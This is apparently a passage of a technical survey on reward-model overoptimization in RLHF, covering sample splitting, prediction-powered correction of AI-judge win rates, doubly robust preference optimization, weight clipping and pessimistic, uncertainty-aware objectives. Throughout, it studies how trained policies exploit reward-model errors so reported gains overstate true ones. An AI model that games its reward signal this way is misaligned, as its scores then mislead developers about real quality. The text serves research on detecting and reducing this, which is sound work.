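No published experiment appears to have compared how much policies overoptimize when trained on cross-fitted versus ordinary reward scores. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports the closest test. The researchers split their preference comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then trained policies on the scores from one half's models and tracked how the other half's models scored those policies.

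Early in training, the two sets of scores agreed closely. Later they diverged, and the second set was lower for policies of every size from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. The researchers called the experiments inconclusive because both sets of reward models might fail in the same ways.

The Gaussian example shows how much such a test can miss. There the error had a variance of 0.25, and at β = 0.5 the reward model predicted a gain of 2.5 when the true gain was 2.0. Suppose half of this variance is noise specific to one batch of comparisons and half is a bias that any batch would produce. A second reward model with the same bias but independent noise would, on average, put the gain at 2.25:

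| | Gain |
|---|---|
| Predicted by the reward model used in training | 2.50 |
| Predicted by a second model from separate data | 2.25 |
| True reward | 2.00 |

The gap between the two predictions measures the optimism due to noise. Neither model's scores reveal the remaining 0.25. Scoring the policy with the second model also leaves its true gain at 2.0, unless developers use those scores to decide when to stop.

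### Why bias survives splitting

Bastani and colleagues show that the error sample splitting fails to detect can be as large as the entire predicted gain. Their most careful version of sample splitting uses four samples: one to fit a predictive model, one to optimize a policy against it, one to fit a second model, and one to evaluate the policy with that second model. The evaluation error is the second model's average error on the policy's choices. Independent noise in the second model averages to zero because the policy couldn't have been selected for it. But if both models overrate the same choices, optimization favors those choices and the second model also scores them too highly.

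In their first construction, a treatment t ranges from 0 to 1. The outcome rises in a straight line to a maximum of 1 at, say, t = 0.99, then drops to 0 at t = 1. An analyst with unlimited data, spread evenly over all values of t, fits a straight line through the origin. The line explains 96% of the variation in outcomes, but it puts the best treatment at t = 1, where the predicted outcome is 0.995 and the actual outcome is 0. A second analyst with separate data would fit the same line and confirm the prediction. A reward model that learned "longer is better" from answers that were rarely too long would fail in the same way.

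A more flexible model would capture the drop, but it would need regularization, which the second construction shows can be just as harmful. Each refugee has one characteristic x, normally distributed around zero, and can go to city A or city B. The expected outcome is b·x in either city, so matching people to cities gains nothing. In the past, nearly everyone went to city B. The data therefore can't show whether x matters everywhere or only in city B, and ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, splits the effect evenly between the two possibilities.

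The fitted model predicts outcomes of about b·x in city B but only b·x/2 in city A, so city A looks better for people with negative x. Sending them there produces a false gain averaging about 0.2b per person, even though the regression can represent the true model, cities were assigned at random, and predictions on past data are accurate. A second sample gives the same answer, because ridge regression again splits the effect evenly. As the sample grows and city A becomes correspondingly rarer, the prediction error shrinks to zero but the false gain remains.

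This is awkward for preference-based training because training a reward model briefly also regularizes it. Scores for poorly covered responses stay near their starting values, which reduces memorization but can give every reward model trained this way the same errors.

The team's review of 55 papers in *Management Science* suggests that few analysts guard even against noise. The team found the papers by using a language model to narrow 875 search results to 111 and then reading those. Of the 53 papers that relied on a predictive model for the evaluation, 35 used the same model that had produced the policy. Only four fitted a separate evaluation model to held-out data. Twenty-five cited the model's accuracy to defend their results, and 19 cited its stability. Nine gave confidence intervals, none of which accounted for the optimization.

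The refugee simulation is a more realistic test. Bastani and colleagues generated refugees to match published statistics on US resettlement and gave them 43 possible locations. Half of each person's chance of finding work depended on personal characteristics and half on the location, with no interaction between them. Every location was full, so moving one person to a better place meant moving someone else out, and no assignment could change the overall employment rate.

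They trained three kinds of model on 33,000 refugees, used each to assign 1,000 other refugees, and repeated the evaluation 250 times. Boosted decision trees, the method used in the best-known study of refugee matching, produced the apparent gains of about 60%. The other two, a penalized logistic regression and a type of random forest, produced smaller false gains, though their ranking changed in other versions of the simulation.

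Evaluating with models refitted to resampled training data removed most of the false gain only for the random forests. It reduced the false gain for boosted trees but left it large, and slightly increased it for the logistic regression. The refitted models still shared data with the original, so the simulation doesn't test a fully separate evaluator, and the argument that splitting isn't a complete remedy rests on the two constructions.

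Real refugee matching seems to work, and the simulation does not show otherwise. In *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) re-evaluated their proposed assignments with methods that use refugees' actual employment outcomes, and found gains consistent with the original estimates. The original method, however, would have reported a large gain whether or not the assignments helped.

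### Splitting data to evaluate a policy

For a trained language model, the four-sample design needs two additions if developers also choose among checkpoints, the versions of the policy saved during training. Picking the checkpoint with the highest score is another round of optimization, so it calls for fresh data afterwards.

| Data | Use |
|---|---|
| Comparisons 1 | Fit the reward model that trains the policy |
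| Prompts 1 | Train the policy |
| Comparisons 2 | Fit the reward model that ranks checkpoints |
| Prompts 2 | Score each checkpoint's responses and choose one |
| Comparisons 3 | Fit the reward model that measures the final result |
| Prompts 3 | Score the chosen checkpoint against the reference policy |

Few developers have enough comparisons to train three good reward models. They could use the same model to select a checkpoint and to evaluate it, but the selected checkpoint's score would then be somewhat too high. If ten checkpoints are equally good and the model's average scores for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.15 too high on average. Checkpoints from a single run are usually similar, so their errors are correlated and the overstatement is smaller.

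Using separate prompts for training, validation and testing takes less compute than cross-fitting reward models, and is already common. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) describes training on 34,994 prompts, choosing checkpoints with a subset of 512 others and reporting results on a further 2,000, but it appears to use one reward model throughout. Separating the prompts prevents a checkpoint from looking good because it happened to suit the validation prompts, but leaves the reward model's errors in the result.

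*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports that an automated search for better instructions to an AI agent raised its score by 0.202 on the questions used to choose the winning instructions, but by only 0.079 on new ones. The gain on the training questions was just 0.090, so memorization doesn't explain the difference. Across three repetitions the gap ranged from 0.034 to 0.160, which suggests luck in the selection and in the judge's scores.

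The final comparison also needs a standard error that includes the evaluator's first-step error, which scoring more responses won't reduce. Cross-fitted scores from policy training can't replace a separate evaluator, because the policy has one set of parameters for all prompts and has been optimized against all five reward models by the end of training.

Using a different pretrained model or different annotators for the evaluator may reduce the bias it shares with the training reward model. But if most people favour long answers too much, every evaluator trained on their choices will have the same bias.

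### Optimizing for a gain that can be verified

Bastani and colleagues' alternative is to evaluate policies with actual outcomes. Inverse propensity weighting takes outcomes recorded under an old policy and weights each by how much more or less likely the new policy is to make the same choice. If the old policy's probabilities are known and the new policy was trained on other data, the estimate is unbiased even if the reward model is poor. But it can be extremely noisy. In the refugee simulation, it was too noisy to be useful because so few people had gone where the new policy would have sent them.

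*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* proposes accounting for this noise when choosing the policy. A predictive model fitted to training data estimates each candidate policy's expected improvement and its expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by the standard error of the later evaluation. The method finds the policies for which neither can increase without reducing the other. The decision-maker picks one of these policies, then evaluates it on test outcomes that were not used to choose it.

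For example, suppose 1,000 people were randomly given one of two treatments, and outcomes have a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 1. For half the people, the better treatment adds 0.2 to the outcome; for the other half, it adds only 0.02. Compared with random assignment, giving everyone the better treatment improves the average outcome by 0.055, with an expected z-score of 1.7. Giving the better treatment only to the first half, and assigning the rest at random, improves it by 0.050, with an expected z-score of 2.2. The second policy gives up about a tenth of the gain but is more likely to pass the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

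The policy with the highest z-score therefore stays close to the old one and moves furthest where the expected benefit is large and the outcomes are predictable. A KL penalty also keeps a policy near its reference, but the penalty doesn't depend on how uncertain the benefit is.

This approach is hard to apply to language models because the weight for a whole response is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the new policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the weight is about 17,000, and a few such responses would dominate the estimate. Using these weights directly is realistic only for very small policy changes or short responses, and it requires human judgments of the old policy's responses that the reward model hasn't already used.

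## Can a small set of human labels correct the reward model's errors?

An AI judge or reward model can score as many responses as developers can generate, but its errors may not average out. Human judgments don't have that bias, but they are scarce. A residual correction combines the two by averaging the model's scores over the large set of responses, then subtracting their average error on a smaller set that people have labelled.

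### Correcting a reported win rate

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new policy's responses to an old one's. She generates 20,000 pairs, with one response from each policy, and an AI judge prefers the new policy's response in 70% of them. People label 500 of these pairs, chosen at random. On those 500, the new policy's win rate is 68% by the judge's labels but 60% by the human labels. The judge overestimates the win rate by 8 points, so the developer subtracts 8 points from 70% to get a corrected win rate of 62%.

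Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, trace it to survey-sampling methods from the 1970s. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives its variance, which amounts to

p(1 − p)/N + (D − b²)/n.

Here p is the judge's win rate on the N judged pairs, D is how often the judge and people disagree, b is the judge's average error, and n is the number of human labels. With 500 human labels alone, the standard error is 0.022. Adding a judge that disagrees with people on 12% of pairs lowers it to about 0.015, the same precision as about 1,000 human labels. If the judge disagrees with people on 25% of pairs, the standard error stays at 0.022.

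Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the human-labelled pairs. With a million judged pairs instead of 20,000, the standard error in the 12% case would fall only from 0.0154 to 0.0151.

Disagreement can be higher than 25%. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on only 68.34% of comparisons. A judge with that much disagreement and the same 8-point bias would raise the standard error to 0.025, so the developer would do better to ignore it. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this by giving an unreliable judge less weight. It starts from the human win rate and adds only a fraction of the difference between the judge's averages on the large and small sets. In the 25% case, the best fraction is about half, which lowers the standard error to 0.019.

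This correction changes only the reported win rate. The policy stays the same.

### Why the judge's errors cancel

Write Z for a person's choice (1 if they prefer the new policy's response, 0 otherwise) and Ẑ for the judge's. The expected value of the corrected win rate is

E[Ẑ] − E[Ẑ − Z] = E[Z],

whatever the judge is like. A different judge would change both averages on the left by the same amount.

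This is a simple case of Neyman orthogonality. Economists use the word nuisance for anything they have to estimate first but don't care about for its own sake, such as the judge here. Let θ₀ be the quantity of interest and η₀ the true nuisance, and let m(W; θ, η) be an expression in the data W that averages zero at the true values. The expression is Neyman orthogonal if, for every candidate η,

d/dt E[m(W; θ₀, η₀ + t(η − η₀))] = 0 at t = 0.

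The condition requires that a small error in the nuisance, in any direction, have no first-order effect on the equation that determines the estimate. It extends Newey and McFadden's condition from a list of coefficients to whole functions such as a reward model.

Ahrens and colleagues illustrate the method with a study of how pay affects the time it takes to fill a job on an online platform. The type of task affects both pay and time. If a researcher adjusts only the time, by subtracting the predicted effect of the task, any prediction error related to pay distorts the estimated effect of pay. If she also subtracts the pay predicted from the task's features, the remaining variation in pay is unrelated to those features, and small prediction errors have no first-order effect on the estimate.

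Double machine learning combines an orthogonal equation with cross-fitting, because orthogonality alone doesn't prevent the bias that comes from fitting and evaluating a model on the same observations. If the developer had fine-tuned the judge on the 500 human labels until it reproduced them all, its measured error would be zero, and the "corrected" win rate would equal the judge's uncorrected one.

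Ahrens and colleagues tested the two parts separately. In one simulation, they estimated how eligibility for a retirement savings plan affects household wealth and recorded how often the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect.

| Method | Intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|
| Orthogonal, cross-fitted | 94.5% |
| Orthogonal, not cross-fitted | 91.1% |
| Cross-fitted, not orthogonal | 83.4% and 85.1% (two methods) |

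Orthogonality mattered more in this case, but cross-fitting mattered more in another simulation, which used 200 instruments (variables that affect the outcome only through the explanatory variable). All the methods there were orthogonal, but their intervals never contained the true value without cross-fitting. With cross-fitting, they contained it 94% to 96% of the time.

Double machine learning also needs fairly accurate first-step estimates, because errors in them still have second-order effects. These errors are usually required to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). Ahrens and colleagues warn that no known method achieves this for a complicated function of many variables unless the function has some simplifying structure. The win-rate example does not need this accuracy because people labelled a random sample of the pairs, so the judge's errors cancel exactly on average.

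### When the labels come from another policy

Developers often have human labels only for pairs of responses from the reference policy but want to know how often people would prefer a new policy, π. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to estimate this win rate.

The simplest way to estimate π's win rate against the reference policy is to average a preference model's predictions. The developer samples responses from π, and the model, ĝ, predicts how often people would prefer each one to the reference policy's response. Any bias in ĝ carries over directly to the estimate.

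The second is inverse propensity weighting, which uses only the labels. With w(y) = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) as each response's weight, it averages

½·[w(y₁)·Z + w(y₂)·(1 − Z)],

where Z is 1 if the annotator preferred y₁. This needs no preference model, but it is wrong if the probabilities for π_ref are wrong.

The doubly robust estimator starts with the prediction average and adds the average of a weighted residual:

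½·[w(y₁) − w(y₂)]·[Z − ĝ(x, y₁, y₂)].

Suppose the reference policy writes lists in half its responses and π writes them in 80%. People prefer a list to plain prose 40% of the time, but the preference model predicts 60%. When both responses have the same format, the true and predicted rates are both 50%. The model's predictions then average to a 53% win rate for π over the reference, while the true win rate is 47%.

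The weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for lists and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for prose. The residual term averages −0.12 in pairs with one list and one prose response. Half the labelled pairs are mixed in this way, so the total correction is −0.06, which lowers the estimate to the correct 47%.

If the developer wrongly believes that the reference policy writes lists only 40% of the time, the weights change and the estimate is 44.7%. With those wrong weights but a correct preference model, the estimate is 47% again, because the residuals average zero. Statisticians call the estimator doubly robust because only the weights or the preference model has to be right. When both are wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. Halving both errors in this example reduces the bias from 2.3 points to 0.5.

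Xu and colleagues tested the estimator on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier in place of human annotators so that they knew the true win rate. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with the same model before fine-tuning, or both. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 3,000 comparisons, the typical (root mean squared) errors were:

| | Correct reference policy | Wrong reference policy |
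|---|---|---|
| Correct preference model | 2 points | 9 points |
| Wrong preference model | 13 points | 21 points |

Having one correct part helped a lot, but an error of 13 points is still large. The error barely fell after 2,000 comparisons, although in theory it should approach zero. This is probably because the team capped the weights at 100, a step not covered by the theory.

### Evaluating one policy or choosing the best

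Even if the estimation method is correct for any one policy, it can overestimate the policy that scores highest. If a developer picked the best of 100 equally good policies whose estimates had independent errors with a standard error of 0.015, the winner's estimate would be about 0.04 too high. Orthogonality doesn't remove this optimizer's curse, because chance in the human labels contributes to it as well as the reward model.

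For a policy fixed in advance, Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true win rate if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct. If both are estimated and the product of their errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, the estimate also has the lowest variance any well-behaved estimator can achieve.

Their training method, doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), looks for the policy that maximizes

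(doubly robust win rate of π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

For the policy it finds, they prove only an upper bound on the shortfall from the best available win rate. The bound is of order

β + √(v/n) + v/n + (reference-policy error) × (preference-model error),

where v measures how flexible the set of policies is. The terms with v/n allow for the optimizer's curse. The guarantee also requires π/π_ref to stay below a fixed limit for every policy the method considers.

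If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the last term becomes the reference-policy error times the reward error. The corresponding bound contains only the reward error for ordinary two-step training and only the reference-policy error for DPO. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that DRPO does better in any given case.

The bound for two-step training is consistent with the earlier result that regret falls with the square of the reward error, because that result holds β fixed and counts the KL penalty as part of the objective, while the bound concerns true reward without the penalty. Since small errors already have only a second-order effect on regret when β is fixed, the residual term should help most with bias, which would otherwise leave the same regret no matter how many comparisons there were.

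In tests on summarizing Reddit posts, an AI judge preferred DRPO's summaries to those of seven DPO variants between 57.5% and 98.5% of the time. In dialogue, DRPO won 57% of comparisons with PPO when both used the same kind of Bradley–Terry reward model, and it performed about as well as DPO. Xu and colleagues trained the dialogue preference models on the same dataset as the policies. If they used the same pairs for both, memorization would have shrunk the residuals and weakened the correction.

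Xia and colleagues propose a similar method, debiased identity preference optimization (DIPO), in which an AI judge supplies the predictions and human labels supply the residuals. It builds on IPO, which maximizes the win rate directly and doesn't assume a Bradley–Terry model. Their proof that the method achieves the lowest possible variance also covers only fixed policies, and it requires the judge's errors to shrink to zero. For the trained policy, their bound includes a term of order √(v/n), where n is the number of human comparisons. More AI judgments reduce a different term, so they can't make up for a shortage of human labels.

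### Correcting the training labels

DRPO and DIPO correct the estimated win rate of the current policy, so their weights change as the policy trains. Xia and colleagues' other method, debiased DPO (DB-DPO), corrects the labels in a fixed dataset. It calculates the DPO loss on many AI-labelled pairs, then subtracts an estimate of the error from the AI judge's mistakes. This estimate is the average difference between the loss with the judge's label and the loss with the human label, over pairs that have both.

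The DPO loss is linear in the label, so the correction simplifies to adding the average of

w·(Ẑ − Z)·h,

where h is the first response's implicit reward minus the second's. Pairs on which the judge and the annotator agree contribute nothing. If only the judge preferred the first response, training lowers that response's implicit reward. The weight w allows for human-labelled and AI-labelled pairs coming from different models. It doesn't involve the policy in training, so it can't grow as that policy moves away from the reference. But the most the correction can do is recover the policy DPO would have learned from human labels on the same pairs, and that policy can still be wrong for the reasons Gopalan and colleagues identified.

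The regret bound for DB-DPO shrinks as the numbers of AI and human labels grow, and its human-label term is smaller when the judge agrees with people more often. However, the bound is divided by ε, the lowest probability that the reference policy gives to any response. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of one half, the response's probability is about 10^(−30), so ε is at most that small. Dividing by ε makes the bound too large to predict how well a language model will do, though it still shows which factors matter.

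Xia and colleagues tested the methods with deliberately biased judges. One favoured the response listed first, one favoured longer summaries, and one favoured text to which it assigned a higher probability. These judges agreed with the target labels only 63% to 67% of the time. By default, 20% of the pairs had target labels.

| Task | DPO on mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO on target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
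| Positive film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

These are win rates against a baseline model's text for the reviews and against dataset responses for the other tasks. DB-DPO closed 29% to 55% of the gap between mixed and fully correct labels.

However, the target labels came from models, not people. A sentiment model supplied them for the reviews. Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the summaries and dialogue, and also judged the results on those two tasks. When GPT-6 Luna judged instead, the gains shrank from 2.8 to 2.2 points for summaries and from 2.6 to 1.6 for dialogue. Each figure comes from a single trained policy.

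DIPO was less consistent. It raised the win rate for summaries from 65.6% to 69.8% with Haiku as judge but lowered it slightly with GPT-6 Luna. A version with an extra term based only on the target labels did better under both judges, at 75.8% and 72.2%. Xia and colleagues note that this term also effectively halves β, so the gain may come partly from a weaker KL penalty.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, used real human labels, though for image generation, combining 1,250 of them with 3,750 labels from a vision-language model. They chose the pairs for human labelling at random from the same pool, so they didn't need to correct for different sources. About 20 raters compared images without knowing which model had made them. Excluding ties, the raters preferred the debiased model to one trained on the uncorrected mixture 54.1% of the time overall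 and 57.3% of the time for visual quality. They preferred a model trained on 5,000 human labels to the debiased one 54.0% of the time overall, so the correction recovered some of the benefit of the missing human labels.

The gains were smaller on a second dataset, where the AI labels matched human labels 93% of the time, compared with 83% on the first. The correction helped least when the model being trained had produced its own labels, probably because its errors were related to the human labels it had learned from.

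Pham and colleagues show that their loss is the same as replacing each human label with

ĝ + (total pairs/human-labelled pairs)·(Z − ĝ).

When people label a quarter of the pairs, the multiplier is 4. If the AI labeller gives the first image a 70% chance of winning and a person rejects it, the new label is 0.7 − 4 × 0.7 = −2.1. A probability can't be negative, and this label makes the loss risky to minimize, because a model that can memorize the pair can lower the loss without limit by moving the first image's predicted chance of winning toward zero. The loss is still unbiased for any fixed model.

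Their theorem for the trained model rules this out by assuming bounded predictions. Under that assumption, the model approaches the best one available as the dataset grows, even if the AI labeller is always biased, provided the share of human labels stays above some minimum. A fixed set of human labels therefore isn't enough to correct an unlimited supply of AI ones. In practice, the team filled half of each training batch with human-labelled pairs, which reduced the multiplier to 2.

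### Orthogonality in reward learning and gradient descent

Developers can also make the first step less sensitive to error. *Preference Learning with Response Time* uses a psychological model in which people decide faster when their preference is stronger. Y is 1 if the annotator chooses the first response and −1 otherwise, and T is the time taken. With time in suitable units, the model implies that the reward gap r equals E[Y]/E[T]. An obvious method estimates the expected time t for each pair, then chooses r to minimize (Y − r·t)². If the estimate of t is 10% too high, r comes out about 9% too low.

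The orthogonal version also uses a rough preliminary estimate of the reward gap, r₀, and minimizes

(Y − (T − t)·r₀ − r·t)².

If t is 10% too high and r₀ is 20% too high, r is only 1.8% too high. The remaining error is again a product of two errors. For linear rewards, the paper proves that this estimator always has lower variance than one based on choices alone. The advantage is greatest when one response is clearly better, because the choice is then predictable but the time still shows how strong the preference is.

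Yu, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Gradients under Nuisances*, study gradient descent that uses an estimated nuisance. They show that the squared distance from the correct parameters has three parts. The first comes from the starting point and disappears with more steps. The second comes from random variation in the gradients and shrinks with the step size. The third comes from the nuisance error, and further training doesn't remove it. This third part is proportional to the square of the nuisance error in general, but to its fourth power if the gradient is orthogonal, so halving the nuisance error divides it by 4 or by 16.

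They also describe a way to make other gradients approximately orthogonal, by subtracting the part predictable from the loss's sensitivity to the nuisance. This can't be applied directly to policy training because it requires the loss to have curvature in the nuisance, and the policy objective is linear in the reward score. DRPO gets its correction from human labels instead. The convergence results also assume that the loss is strongly convex, and so has a single minimum, which isn't true for neural networks.

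### How far old labels can reach

Corrections that reweight old labels become unreliable as the policy moves away from the reference. Suppose the two policies' responses differ only in a feature z, which is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 under both policies and has mean 0 under the reference and m under the new policy. The weight is exp(m·z − m²/2), and the KL divergence is m²/2. The average squared weight under the reference policy is exp(m²), or exp(2·KL).

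Dividing the number of labels by this average gives a rough measure of how many labels from the new policy they are worth:

| KL divergence (nats) | Mean squared weight | Worth of 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3,700 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 1,350 |
| 2.5 | 148 | 67 |
| 5 | 22,026 | 0.5 |

At a KL divergence of 5 nats (the unit when KL is calculated with natural logarithms), half of the new policy's responses exceed a value of z that only about 8 in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses exceed. A dataset may therefore contain almost none of the responses that matter most, and the estimated standard error can then be far too small.

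In the earlier Gaussian example, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference was 2.5 nats at β = 0.5 and 10 nats at β = 0.25. Other kinds of shift can be less severe, but the mean squared weight is never below exp(KL), so 10,000 labels are worth at most 67 at 5 nats and less than one at 10. Best-of-n sampling is close to this limit, with a mean squared weight of n²/(2n − 1). At n = 1,000, where the KL divergence is 5.9 nats, 10,000 labels are worth about 20.

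A better preference model helps by making the residuals smaller, but it cannot eliminate them when people disagree. If people are evenly split between two responses, even a perfect prediction differs from each label by 0.5, and the weights multiply that noise.

### Clipping the weights

The usual remedy is to clip the weights, replacing any weight outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. In training, Xu and colleagues clipped weights to between 0.04 and 2.5, and Xia and colleagues to between 0.8 and 1.25. Clipping keeps a few responses from dominating the estimate, but it brings back some of the bias that the labels were meant to remove.

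In the example with lists, the narrower range changes the weights from 1.6 and 0.4 to 1.25 and 0.8. The correction falls from 6 points to about 2, and the estimated win rate is 50.8% instead of the correct 47%. The wider range wouldn't affect this example, but it would matter for a policy that had moved further. In the Gaussian case at 2.5 nats, 76% of the new policy's responses have weights above 2.5. Capping the weights at 2.5 reduces the mean squared weight from 148 to less than 1, but it also reduces the average weight from 1 to about 0.4. Most of the lost weight belongs to the responses that the new policy favours most.

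Clipping also removes the guarantee that a correct reference policy can compensate for a wrong preference model, because clipping distorts the weights even when the probabilities are correct. Clipping may still be worthwhile in practice. When Xia and colleagues widened the clipping range to 0.7–1.43, DIPO's win rate for summaries fell from 69.8% to 68.8% as judged by Haiku and from 67.0% to 65.4% as judged by GPT-6 Luna. The added noise may have outweighed the reduction in bias, although all the ranges they tried were narrow.

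## How should the variance of a reward score enter training?

Correcting the standard error of a reward score would leave the policy unchanged, just as correcting a regression coefficient's standard error leaves the coefficient unchanged. Variance can affect the policy only if the training objective is changed to include it. Researchers have proposed several objectives that do this, which differ in which variance they use and how much weight they give it. There is also a serious argument that a developer who wants the highest expected reward shouldn't penalize variance at all.

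### From comparisons to the variance of a score

For a linear reward model, Σ_ω, the covariance matrix of the estimated weights, is approximately the inverse of the total information in the comparisons. Statisticians call this total the Fisher information, and in matrix form it is

I = Σ σ(gᵢ)·(1 − σ(gᵢ))·Δφᵢ Δφᵢᵀ,

where gᵢ is the reward gap in comparison i and Δφᵢ is the difference in features. It follows that

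Var(r̂(x, y)) ≈ φ(x, y)ᵀ I⁻¹ φ(x, y).

The estimation variance of a reward score is how much the score would vary if the reward model were trained on different batches of comparisons. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* instead uses "reward variance" to mean the spread of one model's scores across a policy's responses. A wide spread speeds up training, whereas high estimation variance makes the scores less reliable.

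### Why the difference between responses matters

Comparisons don't determine the level of a prompt's scores, so the variance of a single score partly reflects an arbitrary convention. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so the comparisons contain no information about the first weight, and the variance of either score is unbounded. The gap between the two scores equals the second weight, and its variance after 100 evenly matched comparisons is 1/(100 × 0.25) = 0.04.

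The variance that matters for training is therefore

Var(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′)) ≈ (φ − φ′)ᵀ I⁻¹ (φ − φ′),

where φ and φ′ are the features of the two responses. A developer could make the single-score variances finite by fixing the first response's score at zero. That response would then have no variance and the second would have a variance of 0.04. Fixing the second score instead would reverse this. A penalty on each response's own variance would favour whichever response she had chosen to fix.

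Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting a reference vector from all features, and they suggest using the feature vector that appears most often in the data as the reference. The subtraction leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but removes uncertainty that all the responses share.

Ignoring the errors that two scores share can greatly overstate the uncertainty in their difference. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, bounds the probability of a preference by pairing the top of one response's score interval with the bottom of the other's. If two scores each have a standard deviation of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.98, the difference has a standard deviation of only 0.2, but adding the two intervals would suggest 2. Developers with several reward models can avoid this by calculating each model's score difference and then measuring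 how much the differences vary across models.

### Preparing for the worst plausible weights

The simplest form of pessimism subtracts from each score a multiple of its error's standard deviation. Suppose two responses are scored relative to the same baseline, with independent errors. The unfamiliar response scores 2.0 with an error variance of 1, and the familiar one scores 1.5 with an error variance of 0.1. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the unfamiliar response to 1.0 and the familiar one to 1.18, which reverses their order.

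Zhu and colleagues apply pessimism to the whole policy. Their pessimistic maximum likelihood method first fits the weights as usual, then builds a confidence set around them, and finally chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights in the set. If m is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus the reference vector, the method maximizes

ω̂·m − c·√(mᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹m).

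Here Σ_D is the average of ΔφΔφᵀ over the comparisons, λ is a small constant that makes the inverse exist, I in this formula is the identity matrix, and c sets the size of the confidence set. The second term is a multiple of the approximate standard deviation of the policy's average advantage.

They prove that, with high probability, the shortfall in true reward is at most of order √(d/n) times a factor measuring how well the comparisons cover the best policy's average features. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case. They also construct a problem with four possible responses in which picking the response with the highest ordinary estimate has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons above one. In that problem, the pessimistic method's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n.

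These theorems assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the reward is linear in known features. The policies pick the highest-valued response, with no KL penalty, so the theorems don't directly show that ordinary estimates fail in penalized training. Zhu and colleagues regard a penalty for moving away from the original policy as a rough substitute for pessimism.

The guaranteed penalty would also be far too large in practice. With normal errors, a 95% confidence set for 4,096 weights extends about 65 standard errors in any one direction, because it has to allow for a policy that can exploit any combination of errors. For the familiar response, 65 standard errors would be a penalty of about 20 on a score of 1.5. Developers therefore have to choose a much smaller multiple, which the theorem doesn't cover.

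*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) adapts the worst-case approach to language models. Its method, AdvPO, estimates uncertainty from the reward model's last-layer features. It also subtracts the reward of reference responses, which can be good human answers or the starting policy's own, so the penalty applies to the difference in reward.

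A single worst case for the whole policy is less severe than a separate worst case for each response. If a policy writes ten kinds of response equally often, and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, its average score has a standard deviation of only 0.32. A response-by-response penalty would still be based on the full standard deviation of 1.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods using judgments from GPT-4 and people. The percentages below leave out ties.

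| AdvPO compared with | Dialogue: won, lost | Summaries: won, lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31%, 20% | 75%, 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 36%, 25% | 55%, 39% |
| Same uncertainty estimate, penalty on each response | 36%, 25% | 67%, 30% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 37%, 31% | 74%, 17% |

The penalty on differences did better than the penalty on single scores, as the theory suggests. But on summaries, AdvPO's lead over PPO was much smaller when PPO also used the reference responses, so part of the gain probably came from those responses.

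The uncertainty estimate adds up the features of individual responses, whereas the Fisher information uses differences within pairs. As a result, a feature shared by both responses in every pair would look well measured even though the comparisons contain no information about its weight. Subtracting the reference responses corrects this only if the policy's responses share the feature too.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a similar penalty from the features of the starting policy's responses. The penalty detects unfamiliar responses, but a familiar kind of response can also have an uncertain score if annotators rarely compared it with other kinds.

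Pessimism can also help without retraining the policy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies it to best-of-n sampling by selecting the response with the highest pessimistic score. In the paper's Gaussian model, even a selector with access to the true rewards could gain at most √(2 log n) standard deviations on average, or about 2.4 for n = 16.

### Moving less where scores are uncertain

Instead of lowering scores, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, limit how far the policy can move toward responses with uncertain scores. If π and π_ref are lists of probabilities and Σ is the covariance matrix of the scores, the estimated gain r̂·(π − π_ref) has variance

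(π − π_ref)ᵀ Σ (π − π_ref).

Their method maximizes the estimated reward while keeping this variance below a limit.

In their example with three responses, the worst has a very uncertain score, so it often appears to be the best. The starting policy chooses each response a third of the time and has an average true reward of 1.48. In 1,000 simulated sets of scores, ordinary optimization had a 39% chance of producing a policy worse than the starting one, compared with 0.15% with the variance limit. The second figure is presumably an approximation, because 0.15% of 1,000 is not a whole number.

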